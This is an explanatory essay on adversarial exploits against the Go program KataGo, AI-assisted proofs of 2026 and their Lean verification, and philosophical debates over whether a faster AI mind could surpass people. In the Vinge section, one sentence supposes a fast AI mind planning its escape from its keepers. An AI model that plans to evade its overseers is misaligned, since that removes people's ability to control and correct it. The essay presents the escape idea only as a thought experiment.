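Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness.

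KataGo's developers had already added examples of the trick to its training. The improved program beat the original attacker every time. But a retrained attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker trained against KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

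Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. It fell for the same trick.

The different versions of the trick look much alike to a person, and even a novice can learn to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves programs vulnerable, because a program that plays only copies of itself seldom meets an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. A computer found the trick through a large number of games, and people learned it from the computer, not by understanding Go better than KataGo.

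The trick also shows a limit of using one number per player to predict results, as Elo ratings do. KataGo beats the best people, the attacking program beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program, so ratings that fit all three results would rank those amateurs above the best people. Stockfish's rating of 3792 likewise measures its results against other engines playing normal chess, and would not reveal a weakness that none of them had tried to exploit.

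## Mathematical results of 2026: finding, checking and understanding

A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows from earlier ones, whoever wrote it, whereas a chess rating depends on which opponents a player has met. But people may be unable to find a correct proof, or to follow it once they have it.

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. *Finding* them by trial means dividing by each prime in turn until the 23rd, 83, works. *Checking* the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. *Understanding* it means seeing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into a product, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Anyone who knows this can also factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², without trial division.

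In 2026, AI systems helped settle several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In the most famous case, computers confirmed the proof within a day, but mathematicians are still trying to understand why it works.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians show that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and noting that the sum is 2(*m* + *n*). In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author also has to define "even" and justify the step from 2*m* + 2*n* to 2(*m* + *n*) with an axiom or a theorem that someone has already proved in Lean.

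Lean turns the finished text into a chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same rules whether an AI or a person wrote the proof.

Authors rarely start from the axioms, because they can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). This work used to be slow, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human labour (Hales, 2026). AI now does much of the rewriting, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician can have an AI model verify their own results.

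### What people still have to confirm

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem like this:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

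It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

This slip would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would soon find the mistake while trying. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *c* to be smaller than *a*, the statement would be trivially true, because *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is at least *aⁿ*, which is larger than *cⁿ*. Lean would accept a very short proof of something that only looked like Fermat's Last Theorem.

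Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof in Lean, especially if an AI wrote it.

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, or one in which a definition has changed along the way?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Answering the first question can take a lot of reading. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main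 theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

The fourth question is also reasonable, because Lean has had a kernel bug of this kind. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

A Lean check also does not verify an accompanying paper in English. OpenAI announced a result on fluid flow in September, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Torres (2026) summarises their article in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

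### The Jacobian counterexample

People can check some results without a proof assistant. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check most of it.

The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. It is about when one can recover the input from the output. The rule *x* → *x*² cannot be undone, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Its slope is zero at *x* = 0, where the graph changes direction. The rule *x* → 2*x* + 5 has the same slope everywhere, and subtracting 5 and then halving recovers the input. For a single number, any rule with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, so it can be undone.

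With several numbers, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. At each point, it is the factor by which the rule multiplies tiny volumes, and it is negative if the rule also mirrors them. If it is not zero at a point, different inputs close to that point have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, and another rule of the same kind undoes the first.

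Alpöge's counterexample turns three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three others (*u*, *v*, *w*):

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Very close to (0, 0, 0), products of the inputs are negligible, so the output is nearly (*z*, *y*, 2*x*). Doubling *x* doubles volumes and swapping *x* with *z* mirrors them, so the determinant at (0, 0, 0) is −2. A longer calculation, which algebra software does in moments, gives −2 at every other point too.

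The conjecture would therefore require different inputs to have different outputs. The table works out two of them.

| | Input (0, 0, −1/4) | Input (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + *xy* | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3*xy* | 4 | −1/2 |
| *u* | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| *v* | 0 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| *w* | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both inputs give (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The conjecture is false.

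Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed all this with Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the rule leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

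### Could a computer have found it by trying everything?

The mathematician Terence Tao explains why this is unlikely in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The longest term in the map multiplies seven variables together, so its degree is seven. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, and three such polynomials have 360. Their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, which allows 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant one have to be zero. A search would therefore have to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 numbers to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 and 120, but his own formula yields 1,329, and 120 covers only one of the three polynomials.)

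Trying just −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would already produce about 10¹⁷² candidates, and the real map also needs larger numbers.

However, the equations are easier to satisfy than their number suggests. The rule (*x*, *y*, *z*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*², *z*) satisfies all of them, and subtracting *x*² from the second coordinate undoes it. Mathematicians can write down any number of such rules, but they had not found a rule that satisfied the equations and still sent two inputs to the same output.

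Someone who guessed the right structure would also have had much less to search. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen start from a symmetry of the map. Multiplying *x* by a number and dividing *y* by that number and *z* by its square changes each output by a simple factor. With two further conditions, this leaves only 16 possible terms in the three polynomials together. But they chose the conditions after seeing the answer, and they could not explain the coefficients. The AI did not explain how it arrived at the map either.

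### Why three inputs share an output

Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. In a post dated the day after the announcement, Tao retold it using as little specialised mathematics as he could.

Multiplying a linear expression *as* + *bt* by a quadratic one *cs*² + *dst* + *et*² gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the original linear expression. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, so one cannot tell from the cubic alone which pair produced it.

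Now suppose one knows the original pair and changes the cubic slightly. The three factors move only a little, so one can still tell which came from the linear expression, as long as that expression was not also a factor of the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

The pair has five coefficients and the counterexample needs three, so Tao imposes two conditions. The first, *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1, keeps the linear factor distinct from the other two and prevents doubling the linear expression while halving the quadratic. The second, *ad* + *bc* = 1, fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The pairs that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional shape in five-dimensional space. Surprisingly, three freely chosen numbers can label every point of this shape, and polynomials convert the numbers to coefficients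 and back. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

His formulas also explain the table above. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which equals *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). The three inputs correspond to choosing *t*, *s* − *t*/2 or *s* + *t*/2 as the linear factor.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, on which Claude had made partial progress in August, is much harder to check by hand. Its claim about the zeros of the zeta function limits how far the number of primes can be from a simple estimate. For primes below a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that size is at most about 550, and a similar limit holds for much larger numbers, where nobody can count the primes.

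On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for instance, the distribution of primes that end in 7. He released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres reports that written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages.

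The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using Buzzard's four questions.

The first was unusually easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. The statement existed before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. According to Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026), Mathlib's documentation included a note that a proof would be worth a million dollars.

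For the second question, dozens of people compiled the code. For the third, two programs compared the theorem the code proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. For the fourth, Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof. Huxiu reports that Claude wrote one of these checkers, but the certificate doesn't depend on it, because others written by outsiders gave the same result.

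Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein tested both versions on computers at the University of Waterloo, and six kernels accepted the short one (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Much of the original length evidently came from how Claude and Alpöge had written the proof.

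### Who did what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note at length. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity. For example, the polynomial (*x* − 1)² has a double zero at *x* = 1, which one can detect because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so there was no obvious way to apply the method to them.

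Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the primes. There they replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this was one of tens of such contributions and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

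An Anthropic employee gave this account, and Huxiu notes that he published it the day after the company went public. The account cannot be confirmed from the Lean files, which contain the argument but not who thought of each part. If the account is accurate, the result shows what an expert and Claude could do together, but not how far Claude would have got with a less capable guide. By contrast, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises.

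### How much of it people can follow

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results of 20 November by how well people had understood them. A proof about idealised fluids without friction ranked first, and its authors had written it up for human readers. A proof about ordinary fluids ranked second because its strategy was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last. From a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetric functions.

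Rubinstein has partly explained it in a 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to 13 further claims in classical language, but proves none of the 13 outright. A patient reader can see why the hypothesis follows if those claims hold, but has to rely on Lean for the claims themselves. The current version dates from 22 November, before the shorter proof appeared.

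Something similar had happened with the fluid equations. Scientific American reports that in August the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator had a proof that Lean accepted, but the English explanation that language models wrote was barely readable. The two had to work through it one step at a time.

AI proofs may be hard to read partly because they take unfamiliar routes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cited. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and were more likely to differ from human proofs when the proposition was complex. Changing the AI's instructions made little difference. But these are short proofs in elementary geometry, so even an unfamiliar route is easy enough to follow.

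### A proof without AI?

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aims to prove the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as entirely human work and said that Brian Conrad, also a mathematician at Stanford, had studied it for months and that it was looking good so far. Vakil had meant to give Masullo a year to polish it.

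Torres reports that Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the manuscript. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says it is far from ready. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubts that it will work. But *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on that blog, gives little weight to the AI objections, because AI models often flag easily fixed errors as serious.

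If Masullo or someone else repairs the argument, people will have proved the same theorem in their own way at nearly the same time, and AI's advantage will have been speed. If the argument fails, that won't be evidence that people could not have proved the hypothesis, since many earlier attempts also failed.

### Two results that experts have absorbed

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one, there are about two such pairs per point. With a spacing of one fifth, there are about six, because each point has 12 neighbours one unit away. Four of these are five steps along an axis, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other. Still finer grids give more pairs per point, but the number rises extremely slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured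 that no arrangement could do much better, so the number of pairs per point would grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. The model constructed arrangements that exceed this limit.

The proof was short enough for people to examine, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. Several published remarks on it. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes one, Thomas Bloom, who expected similar successes in many other areas because "the frontiers of knowledge are very spiky".

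The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits and may read only some of them. The conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot do this with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Under the conjecture, if a quantum computer needs only a few reads, at least one bit must noticeably influence its answer. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then look for the next influential one, and usually predict the answer after a moderate number of reads.

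According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system from Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof passed Lean's formal check. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also read and understood it.

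### The four comparisons applied to open problems

Famous open problems provide the closest comparison between AI and a whole research field. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years, the unit distance conjecture for 80 and the Riemann hypothesis for 167.

These periods are evidence about *more time* and *more colleagues*, but they overstate how much work was done, since few mathematicians spend their careers on one such problem. They also show only that people had not succeeded yet, and someone might have found Alpöge's map next year. *Ordinary tools* had not been enough either. Mathematicians have had algebra software for decades, and it would have confirmed the Jacobian map at once if anyone had entered it.

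*Teaching* gives a clearer answer. Experts can follow the Jacobian, unit distance and Aaronson-Ambainis results and use their ideas elsewhere, so AI has no lasting advantage in understanding them. Its advantage was in finding them. The evidence is consistent with a quantitative advantage but cannot rule out a qualitative one. Someone can also learn a finished proof without learning how to find the next one, and nobody has described a method that would have led to the Jacobian map.

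The computer's advantage in checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is quantitative. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the original proof once, though two dozen people could share the work. The short version would take one person about five weeks. Whether people can learn the argument is still unknown, because they have had only two weeks and a guide with 13 gaps.

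### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) deny that AI has solved these problems at all. They distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use in further work. Until recently the two went together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They argue that this is only an answer, because a solution has to be both logically correct and intelligible.

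They apply the same standard to people. William Thurston had an ambitious idea about three-dimensional shapes but published incomplete proofs. Critics complained that such work can hold back a field, because others can neither rely on the result nor get credit for completing it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof lets people see for themselves that something is true. With 17 million lines of Lean, everyone has to trust computers instead. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) similarly objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The association also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean community published its certificate about three hours later, which leaves much less reason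 for that doubt but does not affect the objection about understanding.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, set out a similar view of its prize on 4 December in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) reports that the institute called the news a moment of enormous historic significance but said that people must also reach a rigorous understanding of the proof. Formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Huxiu adds that the rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. De Toffoli and Duede point out that the institute had already written, on its page about another prize problem, that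 proof matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

Persiflage agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks it can come later. Conrad had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and compares it to a book taken down from an immense library. Persiflage says that everyone can now try to read it, and "the work on RH can begin".

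Being certain that a result is true is also useful before anyone understands why. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of existing theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. All of them now hold without that assumption, and people can read their proofs. "Empty triumph" is therefore too harsh, even if one accepts De Toffoli and Duede's distinction.

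A more serious difficulty for Persiflage's reply is that people may not do the reading. On 3 September, a few days before OpenAI announced its result on fluid flow, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Weather forecasters would gain little from the answer itself, since their methods already work well. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the techniques they expected to develop while solving it, and they have less reason to develop them once the answer is known.

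The Jacobian counterexample was explained within a day, but it was only three lines long. The Riemann proof is a better test of Tao's worry. Mathematicians will pass that test if they can prove Rubinstein's 13 claims in a form others can read, and then use the chain of theta lifts to prove something that Claude and Alpöge did not.

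## Whether speed, memory and numbers can replace a better mind

The AI systems behind the proofs of 2026 work fast, have read most of the mathematical literature and can run as many copies at once. If human mathematicians could have found the same proofs with those three advantages, AI's lead over them is purely quantitative. But the systems may also think in a better way that people could not gain from more time, memory or colleagues.

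A routing problem shows how much a better method can matter. A salesman has to visit 30 cities and return to the first by the shortest route. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes (29!/2). A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need ten thousand times the age of the universe, and a thousand such computers would still need ten times the age of the universe. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that records the shortest way through each smaller group of cities and reuses it. It takes about a trillion steps (30² × 2³⁰), which one of those computers could finish in 16 minutes.

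A mind can switch methods, however. Someone who thought a million times faster than Held and Karp might have found their shortcut within minutes. Speed can therefore replace a better mind as long as the faster mind keeps finding better methods. People disagree about how far human minds can go this way.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed could replace a better mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". He suggested that "strong superhumanity" would be something more. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

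As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A dog's mind would not reach human insights, however fast it ran.
2. So speed cannot always make up for a less capable mind.
3. Some possible mind may be as far above people as people are above dogs.
4. So there may be insights that people would never reach, however fast they thought.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the third needs support. The best reply is that people, unlike dogs, can improve how they think. A person who gets stuck can invent a notation, or write down a partial result and start from there the next day. People now routinely do things that nobody a thousand years ago would have understood, while dogs solve much the same problems as they did then. A sped-up person might therefore get through something like the history of science, rather than repeating the same life many times as a sped-up dog would.

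That history also took many people and experiments, so one isolated mind might run out of ideas much sooner. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. He also did not think weak superhumanity would have weak effects. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would experience a year in which to plan its escape for every 32 seconds that passed for them.

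### Elephants, ants and people who cannot recognise a tune

Bostrom supports the idea of a better mind by comparing people with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large, well-organised societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do, while even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have both abilities. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above those animals.

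The hunter-gatherers' language, tools and knowledge of plants come from thousands of people who lived before them, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of a better brain from that of greater numbers. It also shows only that one change in brains made a great difference, and a second change of the same size may not be available. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. He argues that brains had already grown far more before people appeared, without any such effect.

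Bostrom's second comparison is with people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, although they are normal in most other ways. Bostrom infers that following a tune takes specialised circuits as well as general intelligence. If so, there could be useful talents that no human has the circuits for. A system with such a talent could do things that people can't, even if it had no more computing power than a brain.

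People can sometimes work around a missing talent. Someone with amusia could use a pitch meter and write down how many semitones each note is above or below the last one. The opening of "Happy Birthday" gives 0, +2, −2, +5, −1, which they could look up in a list of tunes. They would get the right answer in minutes instead of seconds, so they would only be slower than other people. It is less clear that they could write a good tune this way, because they could not look up whether a new tune is good.

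### Problems that may be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds can never solve some problems. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory.

1. Every kind of mind forms concepts in limited ways.
2. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp some things that a monkey cannot.
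3. Human minds evolved too, so they are unlikely to be an exception.
4. So some truths are probably closed to people.

McGinn's main candidate for a problem that human minds cannot solve was how the brain produces consciousness. People can observe experiences only by introspection and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn thought that no concept people could form from either source would connect the two.

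The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply that tools and collaboration extend a mind's limits, and that people can represent many things they cannot picture. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone who follows the pattern from lower dimensions can work out the length of its diagonal. If the sides have length 1, the diagonal of a square is √2 and that of a cube is √3, so that of a four-dimensional cube is √4, or 2. A group can also establish results that none of its members could hold in mind.

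This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limits of unaided thought are final. It doesn't show that every limit can be overcome, because a tool helps only a mind that can use it, and pencil and paper don't help a monkey do algebra. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys don't even have the questions they can't answer, while people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. But being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer.

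McGinn's claim is also hard to test. While a problem is unsolved, nobody can tell whether it is closed to people or just difficult.

### Are people universal explainers?

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, takes the opposite view from McGinn. In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he argues that AI could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. His argument has four main steps:

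1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program.
2. Compared with any other mind, its hardware can therefore fall short only in speed and memory.
3. People can increase both with technology, including whatever technology the other mind uses.
4. So no other mind can understand something that people could not, in principle, understand too.

Deutsch uses this argument to answer the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch says that if they had a special circuit for understanding it, people could build a device that computed the same signals and connect it to their brains.

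The argument's weak point is the step from running programs to understanding. A laptop could run any chess program that fits in its memory, but it can't play chess until someone installs one. Knowing which programs a machine could run gives us little evidence about what it can do now or whether it will ever get the right program.

Deutsch himself says that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have good enough hardware, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics. People must therefore owe their understanding to their program, and universal computation does not establish how far that program can go.

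On the forum LessWrong, the user alanf defends Deutsch by noting that he distinguishes computational universality from whether a program is a *universal explainer*, a mind that can create any explanation. Alanf asks where a limit on understanding would come from if speed and memory are no obstacle.

The human program may have a limit of its own, as an ape's seems to. No theorem rules this out. The evidence that people are universal explainers is that they keep explaining things evolution never prepared them for, such as atoms and distant stars. This evidence is real, but it consists only of successes. A comment on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* observes that people can't think of the things they are unable to think of, and can only notice that they are confused.

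Deutsch's argument also requires the ability to explain to be all or nothing. If it came in degrees, another mind might have more of it than people do. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch answered that the cat follows a very sophisticated program from its genes, and that another cat in the same situation would do the same. He thinks telling a story takes a kind of creativity that no animal has.

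A person can also run a program step by step without understanding what it does. Someone could check any line of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still not know why the hypothesis is true. Another commenter argues that when someone thinks with pencil and paper, the understanding belongs to the person and the paper together. This is no problem when the paper is an ordinary tool. But if the "paper" contributes nearly everything, as it would for a person carrying out an AI model's calculations by hand, it seems wrong to credit the person with the model's insight.

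A comment on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues that limited memory also limits which theories a mind can consider, so a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. Deutsch's answer is to add more memory. But someone whose brain worked with a large computer attached would no longer be a person with ordinary tools, so his argument is about what people could become. Even if he is right, an AI could have a qualitative advantage over everyone alive today.

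### What a mind can do and what it can build

Bostrom distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, which is what it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it can do by first building something more capable. He expects his three forms of superintelligence to differ in direct reach.

| Form | Tasks it suits best |
|---|---|
| Speed | Long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before |
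| Collective | Work that splits into parts, or that needs many skills and viewpoints |
| Quality | Problems whose parts nobody can solve or check separately |

For the last kind of task, Bostrom gives the example of Marcel Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone. An office building full of hack writers would probably not write a novel as good. Bostrom suggests that some scientific breakthroughs and strategic thinking may be similar, because they need new ways of representing a problem, which people could not discover or use.

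Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using three different conceptions of intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a mind can be ten times as fast, but it isn't obvious what being ten times as good would mean. It also argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, since it can try each member's approach in turn. But a group can't always match a fast mind, since ten people looking for one fact on the internet won't find it ten times as fast as one person.

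Bostrom illustrates the power of numbers by imagining a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion has Newton's or Einstein's talent, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once, and he expects discoveries to come very quickly.

A reader disputes this in a comment on the guide. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger population of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blames organisation, because scientists can absorb only so much of what others discover. Another reader thinks scientists make the easiest discoveries first. Early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake with some wires attached, but later ones needed several perfectly clean, precisely stacked layers.

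These explanations have different consequences for AI. Copies that share what they learn could avoid many of the organisational problems. But if the remaining discoveries are harder, they will be harder for everyone, including a better mind. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical growth in chip performance now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that if the computing available to AI grows tenfold a year, it would be enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year.

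Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, even if their direct reach differs, because each could eventually build the others. People also have this indirect reach if they can eventually build any of them.

Bostrom's argument assumes that a mind can build something better than itself. This does not require the builder to understand everything its creation will do. AlphaZero's developers, for example, could not play chess as well as it does. The argument also assumes that the builder has enough time and resources, and that nothing stops the project. It does not apply to every mind, since a dog that thought faster would still never build a person. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that people have crossed some threshold that dogs have not, which is close to Deutsch's view.

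Deutsch and Bostrom differ on what counts as "people". Deutsch treats added hardware as part of the person who uses it, while Bostrom treats a newly built system as another mind with a greater direct reach. The four comparisons do not count the AI system itself as an ordinary tool, so they compare direct reach.

### A rounder ball or a taller tower

A better mind would matter less if human minds were already close to the best possible. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test, suggested this in March 2026, in posts that Noahpinion quotes. He described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it is how efficiently a mind turns information into useful results, and that this efficiency has a maximum. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get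 much rounder.

A guessing game has a bound of this kind. Someone picks a number from 000000 to 999999, and you may ask only yes-or-no questions. Going through the possible values of each digit in turn takes about 32 questions on average, but halving the remaining numbers each time never takes more than 20. No mind can guarantee success with fewer than 20, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 of the million numbers. A clever twelve-year-old can therefore play this game as well as any superintelligence, though not as fast.

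Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from external tools.

Critics can accept that a bound exists and still doubt that people are near it. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that people can play noughts and crosses perfectly and choose lunch from a menu about as well as possible, but fall short of that at many tasks, such as winning at Go. AI Impacts adds that brains evolved with limits on energy and head size that computers do not have. If there is a bound, it seems to differ for each task, and people are far from it on some tasks.

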